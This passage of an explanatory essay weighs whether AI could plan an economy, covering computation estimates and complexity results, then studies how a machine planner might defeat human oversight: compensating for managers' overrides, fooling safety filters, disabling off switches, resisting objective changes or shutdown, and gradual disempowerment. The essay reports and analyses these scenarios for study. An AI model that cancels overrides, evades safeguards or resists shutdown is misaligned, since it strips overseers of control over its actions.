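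Martinelli turns this into a claim that no AI could ever plan an economy. He calls an agent reactive if it can work out how to reach a given goal, and proactive if it can generate new goals. He argues that entrepreneurs are proactive and AI is not. But the toy is weak support for his claim, because combining known objects to meet a known need is a search problem, and a machine with a list of what is in the kitchen might well find the marbles first. AI agents also routinely set themselves intermediate goals. It is harder to say whether they can originate a final goal, but designing a toy for a crying child doesn't require that.

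The Walkman is a better example. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 over the rest of the company's objections. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. According to the Cosmos Institute, no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because people came to want it partly by seeing it.

A planner could still have made a few thousand units and put them in the shops to see whether people bought them. That is roughly what Sony did, and a planner for a whole economy could run many more trials than any one company. If knowledge comes from trying things, a machine can acquire it by experimenting. The discovery argument therefore rules out only a planner that works out everything in advance.

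An experimenting planner would still lack two things that markets have. The first is other investors who can fund an idea it rejects. An inventor whom Sony turns away can go to another company or an investor, but if a single planner controls all the capital and judges that a tape player must record, nobody makes the Walkman, which could only play tapes. The planner could set money aside for people who disagree with it, but if they kept some of their gains and bore some of their losses, it would be rebuilding a capital market.

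The other is someone who bears the loss when an experiment fails. An entrepreneur who bets wrongly loses his own capital, as the Cosmos Institute says, but he often loses his investors' money too, and his employees lose their jobs. Still, the people who put up the money chose the risk and have a reason to be careful, and the project stops when their money runs out. A planner has no money of its own to lose. When its experiment fails, the public bears the loss, including people who would have advised against it. The planner could follow a rule to abandon failing projects, but nobody could enforce that rule without the power to override the planner.

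The institute considers dismantling the price system the largest experiment of all, and calls it an irreversible collective wager. A gradual change might be less risky, since a country could hand one industry over to a machine and watch what happened. This would reduce the risk only as long as people could still take the industry back.

### How large the calculation is

Soviet planners worried about the amount of arithmetic too. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* cites one Soviet economist's estimate that the whole population of the world would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine's plan. The best-known modern figure comes from Engelhardt's *Central Planning's Computation Problem* (2013), which considers distributing 80,000 consumer goods among 6 billion people to produce the greatest total satisfaction. This takes 480 trillion equations,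 roughly one for each pairing of person and good. Engelhardt calculated that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, working together, would need 10.5 quintillion years to solve them.

He also makes the planner's task easier by assuming that it already knows exactly how much each person would enjoy each good and doesn't have to produce anything. The figure is enormous because he assumes the planner uses Gaussian elimination, a general method for solving linear equations exactly. This takes about (2/3)n³ operations for n equations, so ten times as many equations take a thousand times as long.

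Cottrell and Cockshott had shown 20 years earlier how much the method matters. They had a different problem, which was to calculate the labour content of every product in an economy with 10 million products. They assumed a mid-1980s supercomputer that could carry out 200 million instructions a second.

| Method | Steps for n products | Time for 10 million products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian elimination | n³ | 1.5 million years |
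| Repeated approximation, 20 rounds | 20n² | 3 years |
| The same, skipping inputs a product doesn't use | 20 × 100 × n | 17 minutes |

The coal and steel example uses repeated approximation. The last saving comes from *sparseness*. A table of 10 million products by 10 million inputs has 100 trillion entries, but nearly all are zero because most inputs aren't used in most products. Bread, for example, contains no ball bearings. Cottrell and Cockshott assumed that a product has 100 direct inputs on average, and had the computer store only those.

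Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, also disputed the estimate of 10.5 quintillion years. He pointed out that Gaussian elimination doesn't apply to the problem, because nobody can receive a negative amount of a good and the method can't enforce that limit. His own method gives everyone an equal share of each good, then moves some of it from people who would gain less than average from a little more to people who would gain more. With 10,000 goods and 10,000 people, it took about a minute on a desktop computer. He estimated that Engelhardt's full problem would take about five minutes on a machine that does a quadrillion operations a second.

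Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, accepted that the original method was inefficient. They also found a gap in Cottrell's method, which ignored how goods affect each other's value, as a baseball affects the value of a bat. Allowing for this, they estimated that the 2013 problem would take about eight minutes. They then enlarged the problem to 373 million goods (the number of products on Amazon) and 8.2 billion consumers and businesses, and estimated that a single leading supercomputer would need 108,529 years.

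Those two results are inconsistent. By the paper's scaling rules, eight minutes for the small problem implies about 105 years for the large one. Cottrell's desktop timings support the longer figure, and suggest that the small problem would take nearly six days. Either way, the large problem would not take quintillions of years, but Boboc repeats that claim in his reply to the *Financial Times*.

The estimate of 108,529 years also assumes that every good affects the value of every other, so the computer must consider how having a tin of tuna changes each person's enjoyment of a bat. If each good interacts with only 100 others, the same number as in Cottrell and Cockshott's table, the work falls by a factor of about 3.7 million and the calculation takes 11 days. The electricity required, which the paper warns could be hundreds of times the world's output, falls in proportion.

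Real planning would be harder than this, because production is rarely linear and plans have to look ahead. But getting the data is a bigger obstacle than solving the equations. Crooked Timber's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* lists what a planner would need before starting, including complete and accurate knowledge of every resource and of what each plant can do. The categories of goods must also be so fine that everything within one is interchangeable. The first Soviet input-output table, in 1960, covered 157 products in an economy that had millions.

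### Hardness results after October 2026

Computer scientists have a more rigorous version of the objection. They prove that some problems are hard for any method, usually by assuming that some other problem is hard. One such assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables, takes time that grows exponentially with n. Aaronson (2026) reported that an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), slightly slower than exponentially.

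The main results about markets never relied on that hypothesis. Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets*, studied the task of finding prices at which every market clears at once, or nearly does. For broad classes of preferences they proved it PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though nobody knows a fast way to find it, and a fast method for a PPAD-hard problem would solve them all. The new 3-SAT algorithm gives no such method, so the result stands. (With the simplest preferences, where each extra unit of a good is worth as much as the last, fast methods already exist.)

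Some sharper estimates of difficulty use a separate assumption. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players (2026)* assumes PPAD-ETH, under which the basic PPAD problem takes time of about 2ⁿ, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The new algorithm reduces the exponent by only a logarithmic factor, so it doesn't refute PPAD-ETH either.

Results that did assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis are now weaker, but not worthless. According to one of them, a fast method for finding a nearly stable outcome with a high total payoff in a strategic game would also solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√n steps. That is still far faster than the new algorithm, so such a method would be surprising even today.

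These results don't favour markets over planners. If no computer can find the equilibrium prices quickly, millions of buyers and sellers can't find them quickly either. Prices in real markets are only roughly right, and a planner would only have to do as well. The results also describe the worst cases, which real economies may not resemble. An article publicised by the Mises Institute uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that planning is uncomputable even in principle. But a planner needs a workable plan, not a procedure that settles every conceivable case, and any limit the theorems put on planners would apply to firms too.

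### Glushkov's network and Cybersyn

The Soviet Union was one of two governments that came close to testing computerised planning. In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network for the whole Soviet economy. According to the Cosmos Institute, the CIA was worried enough to set up a special task force. Glushkov promised that the network would pay for itself several times over, but it would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the Soviet authorities never built it.

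Chile got further under Salvador Allende, whose socialist government launched Cybersyn, a project based on the work of the British management theorist Stafford Beer. State-run factories sent their production figures to Santiago by telex, and a computer there checked them for signs of trouble. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and which trucks were still running. The project ended with the military coup of 1973.

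Glushkov's network never ran, so it isn't evidence that planning by computer fails, and a government may refuse a trillion-dollar project for many reasons. Cybersyn is only weak evidence that such planning works. It helped officials monitor state industry and respond to an emergency, but it didn't calculate prices or plan the whole economy, and it ended too soon to show whether managers would learn to send it flattering figures.

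### Which planners the arguments defeat

Hayek's and Kirzner's arguments count heavily against a planner that replaces markets altogether. Such a planner would have to predict what people want without watching them choose, and decide which new products to try when nobody else is free to prove it wrong. Doing this is not logically impossible, though Martinelli thinks it is. But each way of solving these problems, such as letting people refuse offers or giving dissenters capital to risk, brings back part of a market.

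A planner that sets every price but lets people decide what to buy and make, as Lange proposed for most goods, has an easier task because it can correct its prices by trial and error. New goods are harder to price. Robert Murphy, an economist whom Engelhardt cites, objected that planners would need prices for every conceivable good as well as every existing one. They could wait for someone to propose a product and its price, but that person would then be doing the entrepreneur's job and would need a reason to do it.

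These arguments are much weaker against a planner that only adjusts the prices people agree on, like Parson's Pigovian Max. Such a planner can still use live market prices, and a rough estimate of the harms it corrects can be enough. Martinelli says his case is not against government intervention in markets.

A machine planner could have difficulty if it did more than correct for harm. Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute want AI intermediaries to pay suppliers according to how much they benefit their customers. The Cosmos Institute objects that such payments would depend on a system's estimate of a person's own estimate of what is good for them. People who were free to leave an intermediary could compare its judgment with their own, but they couldn't leave a single planner for the whole economy.

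Profits are a harder case. Parson would have Max take away the excess profits of monopolies. For a time after 1979, Sony's profits on the Walkman could have looked much like a monopolist's, although Sony earned them by being right when its own surveys were wrong. A planner that taxed such profits away would discourage people like Morita, and it would never see the products they then didn't try to make. Parson's proposed prizes for inventors would help only if the planner could recognise a good bet after the fact and pay enough for it. An official who heard from frustrated inventors could lower the tax, but if nobody could overrule the planner, the inventors would have to wait for it to notice that products were missing.

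## The case that a planner would work around its overseers without meaning to

A country that feared a machine planner could let managers and ministers override it. People in Asimov's story can override the Machines, but if Susan Calvin is right, doing so makes no difference, even though the Machines don't want power. Researchers have since worked out several ways a machine could avoid its overseers' control just by doing its task well.

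### How error correction cancels an override

Suppose a planner's objective is for a group of mines to deliver 100 tonnes of ore a week, so it orders 100 tonnes. The managers think this is too much, perhaps because the night shift is exhausted, so they override the planner and deliver 90. Their decision stands for that week.

The planner works out the next order with a simple rule:

new order = last order + (100 − last delivery)

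The delivery was 10 tonnes short, so the planner orders 110. The managers again deliver 10 tonnes less than ordered, so 100 tonnes arrive. If they notice and double their cut, the delivery falls short for one more week.

| Week | Order | Managers' cut | Delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 20 | 90 |
| 4 | 120 | 20 | 100 |

The managers override every order, and the mines still deliver what the planner was aiming for. The planner's rule doesn't mention managers, and it would produce the same orders if 10 tonnes a week fell off a conveyor belt. Engineers call anything that pushes a system away from its target a disturbance, and the planner corrects for one much as a thermostat corrects for an open window. It can't distinguish a deliberate cut from an accidental loss because its data contain only orders and deliveries. Even if the managers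 could enter a reason for the cut, the planner would issue the same orders unless its objective gave some weight to the miners' tiredness.

Unpredictable overrides are only slightly more effective. Suppose the managers toss a coin each week and cut either nothing or 20 tonnes from the planner's order. The planner can't get any single week right, but if it orders 110 every time, it will receive either 110 or 90, for an average of 100.

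A fixed ceiling is stronger. If the managers never deliver more than 90 tonnes, the simple rule raises the order by 10 every week without getting any more ore. But a planner for a whole economy has other ways to get ore. It could open another mine and take the missing 10 tonnes from there, so the managers would no longer limit the total.

Whether a machine learns to do this depends on how its developers train it. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied what happens in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, when somebody changes the system's actions before they take effect. Some training methods judge a whole strategy by the total reward that follows. A planner trained this way would find that ordering 110 tonnes scores better than ordering 100. Other methods, including a standard one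 called Q-learning, estimate the value of each action as it was carried out. A planner trained this way would learn that delivering 100 tonnes is best, so it would keep ordering 100 even while the managers delivered 90. Langlois and Everitt proved that these methods settle on the strategy that would be best if nobody interfered.

They also describe how a system trained on total reward might avoid interference altogether. It could steer towards situations where its overseers have less effect, for instance by hiding from them or disabling an off switch in advance. It could also choose actions that don't trigger their safeguards. In an earlier experiment they cite, a system learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its actions.

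So developers could, in principle, build a planner that doesn't work around overrides. But Langlois and Everitt point out that a system that ignores changes to its actions also fails to detect and avoid damage to itself. A planner that doesn't compensate for the managers' cut won't compensate for a worn conveyor belt either. Such losses are common throughout an economy, so the planner's builders would have a good reason to choose the method that corrects for them.

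### Overseers who react too slowly

People who oversee a machine run a feedback loop of their own, in which they compare the results with what they wanted and step in if necessary. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, worried that the machine's loop would be faster. In the mining example, managers who reviewed the planner's orders once a quarter would affect about one weekly delivery in thirteen.

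Wiener compared such overseers to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who fall over because they can't feel where their limbs are. An official with a working stop button may likewise not learn in time that she should press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The machine never resists the owner, but by the time he finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he has a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles and may be bankrupt.

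He doubted that people could come to understand the machine quickly enough to solve this. Draughts programs in 1960 could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but possibly long after it had finished. He thought that if they couldn't intervene in time, they should be very sure of the purpose they had put into it.

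### Why shutdown is bad for almost any task

A planner that looks ahead could act before anyone overrode it. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, he gave the example of a chess robot. A robot that has been switched off can't play chess, so one that chooses its actions by how much good chess will result will try to stay on, even if its designers didn't give it a wish to survive.

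Adding restrictions may not help. Suppose the designers make the robot averse to changing its own code. If a change would improve its chess, Omohundro expects the robot to treat the aversion as one more obstacle, and perhaps to build a second program that does the forbidden calculation.

He also expected such systems to protect their objectives, which matters more for a planner than for a chess robot. Suppose parliament sets output as the planner's objective and later proposes to change it to output minus the damage from pollution. The planner forecasts that the change would lower output from 100 to 85. Under its current objective, this is as bad as a flood that destroys 15 units of output, so a plan that happens to delay the vote would score higher than one that lets it go ahead. People who gave up control of individual decisions, believing they still controlled the objective, could then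 lose control of both.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this step, arguing that being rational about how to achieve a goal doesn't require keeping the goal. But a planner that scores its options by forecast output will give the amendment a low score whether or not that is rational.

### The power-seeking theorem

Omohundro's argument was informal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it.

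A hypothetical planner can either accept shutdown or keep running and settle the economy into one of three lasting states: mostly farming, mostly industry or mostly services. Its objective gives each of the four outcomes a different score. There are 24 ways to assign four scores to four outcomes, and shutdown gets the top score in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the planner does best by staying on. If it could reach 99 lasting states instead of three, shutdown would get the top score in only 1% of the possible assignments.

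The proof works by swapping scores. For any objective under which shutdown is best, swapping the scores for shutdown and industry gives a new objective under which industry is best, so the planner should stay on. Each objective that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that favours staying on. If staying on leaves three states to choose from, there are three counterparts, one for each possible swap.

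Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by the best score a system could reach from its current position, averaged over many possible objectives. If scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, a system with only one possible outcome scores 1/2 on average. With a choice of two outcomes it averages 2/3, and with a choice of three, 3/4. Shutdown leaves the system only one outcome, and therefore the least power.

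The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The system follows an optimal policy, meaning a strategy that no other strategy can beat.
- The world has a finite number of states, and the system always knows which one it is in.
- In the broadest version, only the average score over the very long run counts, so it doesn't matter what happens along the way.
- The outcomes available after one choice must include a copy of those available after the other. Shutdown easily meets this condition, because it is a single dead end.

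Even then, seeking power isn't always best. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to three outcomes and the other leads more directly to two of the same three. The first path gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is better for two-thirds of objectives, because the first is a detour unless the best outcome is the one that only it reaches. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

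### Does the theorem apply to a real planner?

The theorem counts objectives as if they were picked at random, but developers try to choose good ones. It also describes perfect strategies, which training doesn't produce. Turner later decided that thinking about optimal policies at all had been misguided. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he said there was no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity's existence without anyone giving them a large-scale task.

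That is less reassuring about a planner than about a chatbot. Turner still took seriously the danger of people instructing AI systems to complete large-scale projects, and running the world economy would be the largest project anyone has given a machine. Turner also still took seriously the danger of power becoming concentrated in opaque, non-human decision-making systems.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. When Sia makes a one-off choice between any two acts, her desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. This result is compatible with the theorem because Gallow lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about as well as which outcome it is. She might prefer an industrial economy that people agreed to over one that she brought about by disabling a switch. Turner's planner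 cares only about the final state, and refusing to shut down leaves it several to choose from.

Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. If Sia wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the milk.

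He did find some biases that hold for random desires. Sia would tend to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, and give her more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival or gathering resources, and concluded that the argument offers at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe. But the biases towards preserving desires and having more choices are a problem for oversight, because overseers need to be able to change a planner's objective and close off some of its options.

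It is probably better to look at the objective people would actually give a planner than to average over random ones. Running an economy, unlike fetching milk, never ends and uses nearly every resource there is. Suppose the planner expects to produce 100 units of welfare a year, and expects the officials who would replace it to produce 80. By the planner's own measure, a shutdown would lose 200 units over ten years, so it would prefer any plan that prevented the shutdown and lost only 5.

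The result depends heavily on how far into the future the objective extends. If the objective counted only outcomes in the current year, a planner in December would lose nothing from a shutdown planned for January and would have no reason to prevent it. But it would also have no reason to repair a bridge that wasn't going to collapse until spring.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also object that a system might value power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it. Nation-states seek power, but they don't usually annihilate all their rivals. This is a good reply to predictions of extinction, but a planner could leave everyone alive and prosperous and still make their overrides useless. Doing that would take much less power, and much less interest in having it, than destroying humanity would.

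### The off-switch game

So far the planner has treated human decisions as disturbances or threats, but it could treat them as information instead. If the managers cut deliveries by 10 tonnes, that may be evidence that 100 tonnes was too much.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine would gain by deferring to a human. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't certain whether she would want its plan. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

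Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that the plan is worth +10 to her and a probability of 0.4 that it is worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the human never makes a mistake, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 6:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, so no one has to order it to. The human knows something the robot doesn't, and the robot serves her better by letting her use that knowledge.

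Real overseers make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, she blocks some good plans and allows some bad ones:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot serves her better by not letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

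The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the plan is bad. This is no accident. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, waiting beats acting only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be. A more accurate planner therefore gains less from asking:

| Planner's confidence that its plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Gain from waiting | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
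| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | None |

An official who was wrong about one plan in twenty would be an excellent judge of economic policy. A planner that was 60 or 90 per cent confident in its plan would wait for her decision, but at 99 per cent it would not, even though its aims were the same.

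The human's choice also has to depend on whether the plan is good. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch pressed at random to lightning. The planner in the mining example is in the same position because its rule treats the managers' cut like spillage from a conveyor belt, so it can't take the cut as a reason to want less ore.

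High stakes can restore the incentive to wait. Suppose the planner is 99 per cent confident, but a bad plan would lose 1,000 instead of 10. Acting is now worth −0.1, slightly worse than doing nothing. Waiting is better than either if the human is wrong less than about half the time. So even a very accurate planner could have good reason to consult people before a decision that might be catastrophic, provided it recognised the danger.

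These figures assume a simple pattern of error. *The Off-Switch Game* uses a more realistic one, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original game's assumptions as unrealistic too, so it solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

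### Russell's remedy

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the game's inventors, thinks AI developers have been building the wrong kind of machine. In what he calls the standard model, people write down an objective and the machine maximises it. In 2016 he described an alternative in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, using a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. He restated his three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In paraphrase:

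1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell's planner would have an estimate that people want about 100 tonnes, rather than a target of 100. When the mining managers delivered 90, it would lower the estimate, or at least look into why.

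A machine that is unsure about its objective has a reason to wait for a human decision only if it can still learn something from that decision. If it can't learn any more about its objective, it may as well average over the possibilities and maximise the average. With the figures above, it would act and collect its expected 2.

That is also the weakness of the remedy, because the more the planner learns about people, the less it can learn from their next decision. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Russell's answer in 2016 was that the machine may never be completely certain, but it can stop deferring without complete certainty. In the table, an official who is wrong one time in twenty loses her influence once the planner's confidence passes 95 per cent.

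A planner would have many ways to learn what people want besides seeing whether they switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself. A planner for the world economy would have records of what billions of people buy, refuse and complain about. It might even influence what they want. Russell says that the algorithms that choose what people see on social media learn to make their users' clicks more predictable. He thinks no one yet knows how to stop a machine from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

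Developers could deliberately keep the planner uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value. The loss was larger when the robot had more options to choose from, and a planner for a whole economy has an enormous number of them.

One of two better defences of the remedy is that people know things besides their own preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot could understand someone's wishes perfectly and still lack a fact that makes its plan disastrous. For example, a mine manager may have heard a beam creak that morning. Hayek expected people to keep knowing things that the planner doesn't, and as long as they do, the planner has a reason to let them object. But this defence only protects overrides by people with local knowledge, and a minister in the capital may have very little.

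A planner's confidence can also be misplaced. Suppose the planner is 99 per cent confident that each plan is good, but only 60 per cent of its plans are, while the official is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Each decision is then worth 2 if the planner acts alone and 5 if the official decides, so letting the planner act alone loses 3 per decision. If the planner's confidence were justified, acting alone would be worth 9.8 and leaving the decision to the official would be worth 8.9, so involving the official would lose only 0.9.

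With these figures, people should insist on making the decision themselves unless they are more than about 77 per cent sure that the planner's confidence is justified. They would have to impose this requirement from outside the planner, because the planner would make the same calculation and conclude that it needn't ask them, whether or not its confidence was justified.

### Is this different from having an agenda?

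In each of these cases, humans lose control because the planner acts on a target, a forecast or an estimate of what people would like, even though it did not start out seeking power. A manager whose overrides no longer work might reasonably not care whether the planner intended that result.

Omohundro's argument suggests that a planner's behaviour may not show whether it means to work around its overseers. He relies on a theorem from economics about agents whose choices are consistent enough that nobody can exploit them, for instance through a circle of trades that leaves them poorer. The theorem holds that such an agent behaves as if it were maximising some objective, but it doesn't establish what the agent wants, or whether it wants anything. Gallow asks why an intelligent machine would need desires to manage someone's finances or direct air traffic, since most existing technology has them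 only in a loose, metaphorical sense. Cappelen disagrees, and he and Dever have argued that even current language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The mining example holds on either view, because a rule that adds up shortfalls cancels the override whether or not the planner has a mind.

How to prevent the problem depends on whether the planner has a hidden wish for control or is only correcting errors. Its builders would have to find and remove a hidden wish. But if the planner is only correcting errors, a search for hostile motives would find nothing, and the overrides would keep failing. The builders would instead have to change the objective, the training method or how far ahead it plans, and each of those changes makes it worse at some part of its job.

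The two kinds of planner should also behave differently when an override has no effect on output. If ministers wanted to take over the naming of new railway stations, for example, a planner that cares only about output would have no reason to resist, but one that values control for its own sake might. This would be a reasonable way to tell them apart, but it would work only with overrides of that kind. People mostly override a plan because they want something it doesn't provide, and those overrides usually do reduce output, so both planners would have a reason to work around them.

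## The case that control would pass to machines gradually, with no one deciding it

People could lose control of the economy without anyone building a machine to plan it. Thousands of firms and agencies could each hand a few more decisions to their own AI systems, until those systems together determined what the economy produced and who got it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any system seeking power or any sudden leap in AI's abilities. They think the loss could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

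### How delegation becomes hard to undo

In a hypothetical haulage market, every firm employs people to plan routes, set prices and choose suppliers. A delivery costs each firm $100, and competition keeps the price at $100. One firm gives these decisions to an AI system and cuts its cost to $95. Its rivals have to do the same or lose customers, and the price falls to $95.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to be strong, because a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. The AI can also work around the clock, and its owner doesn't have to pay it a minimum wage. People may still do some of the work for a while. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. A cheaper team can win the business even when its work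 reflects human values less well.

Once AI does the planning, firms stop paying for human planners. Some stop training them even earlier, because the skill takes years to learn and a machine is about to take it over. Then suppliers and customers automate too, and orders arrive faster than anyone can read them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this dependence on AI as self-reinforcing, since a firm whose partners run on AI needs more AI to keep up.

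With invented figures, a haulage firm that relied on human planners would face these losses:

| Stage | Its cost per delivery | Market price | Its loss per delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rival has delegated | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| All its rivals have delegated | $100 | $95 | $5 |
| Experienced planners have left the trade | $115 | $95 | $20 |
| Suppliers and customers also run on AI | $150 | $95 | $55 |

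Each firm only made a sensible choice to save $5, and nobody decided that going back should cost $55. If all the firms went back together, they could raise the price to cover their costs, and customers would pay $5 more per delivery at the second stage or $55 more at the last. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the final stage to a power grid, which a country can't shut off without immense harm.

Overrides still work in this market, unlike in the mines, where the planner cancelled out overrides by raising its orders. A haulage manager can reject any route the AI proposes and send the lorry on the one she prefers. But she loses money each time, and rivals who don't interfere take her customers.

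*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives another reason for delegation to continue. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) In the paper's model, economic growth could approach the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 per cent a year, but only if machines also make the managerial and political decisions, because slow human decisions would hold back everything else. An economy growing at 25 per cent a year doubles in about three years, while one growing at 3 per cent takes about 23. A country that kept people in charge would give up more and more output, and Growiec and Prettner doubt that such restraint could last.

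### Influence that comes from being needed

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that depending on machines doesn't by itself take power away from people. Everyone depends on the power grid, but that doesn't give the grid control over what they do. The paper treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. So anyone arguing that control would pass to machines gradually must also explain why people's influence would fall.

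Some of that influence is explicit. People vote, go on strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important part is implicit, in that institutions serve people fairly well because they depend on people to run. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. A café sells coffee to people because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work instead, people would lose the wages they spend as customers, and a strike would no longer stop production.

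In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people remain well off but control less of the economy. If people's income doubled from 80 to 160 while total income grew from 100 to 1,600, their share would fall from 80 to 10 per cent. Most businesses would then have little reason to cater to people. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Wages may be a poor warning sign, because in a simplified model in the paper they rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task.

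Governments also need people to pay taxes, carry out the law, and serve as soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a *rentier state*, which is funded by revenue from a source such as oil and so can ignore its citizens.

*Position* (2026), which proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens, makes the same comparison. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries, so the claim is wrong about them. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, because a government with oil money can look after people without having to answer to them. Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a government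 no longer depends on taxpayers.

This account also challenges Susan Calvin's closing argument in Asimov's story, that humanity never controlled its economic fate. Perhaps nobody understood the forces that governed the old economy, but they worked through human labour and spending, which kept the results roughly in line with what people needed.

### How economy, culture and state weaken one another

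Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would shift the problem rather than solve it. People who used to fund the government would now depend on it, so the government would gain power over them just as it lost its main reason to listen to them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on fighting the tax, much as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes.

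Culture might not correct this either. In the past, beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it, which limited the damage they could do. If AI systems write and spread ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers. An ideology that taught people to see human control as old-fashioned, for example, would weaken support for the laws that protect that control.

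Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas real societies notice threats, form movements and fight back. He expects the belief that very powerful AI is coming to cause upheaval, perhaps before the AI arrives, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. This makes a smooth loss of human control less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Strikers have the most power while their employer still needs them, so resistance that began late could be large and still fail.

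### Why checking could become the scarce input

People who want to keep control of AI systems have to check their work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the scarce input in the economy while the work itself becomes cheap. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks.) They give each task two costs:

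cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

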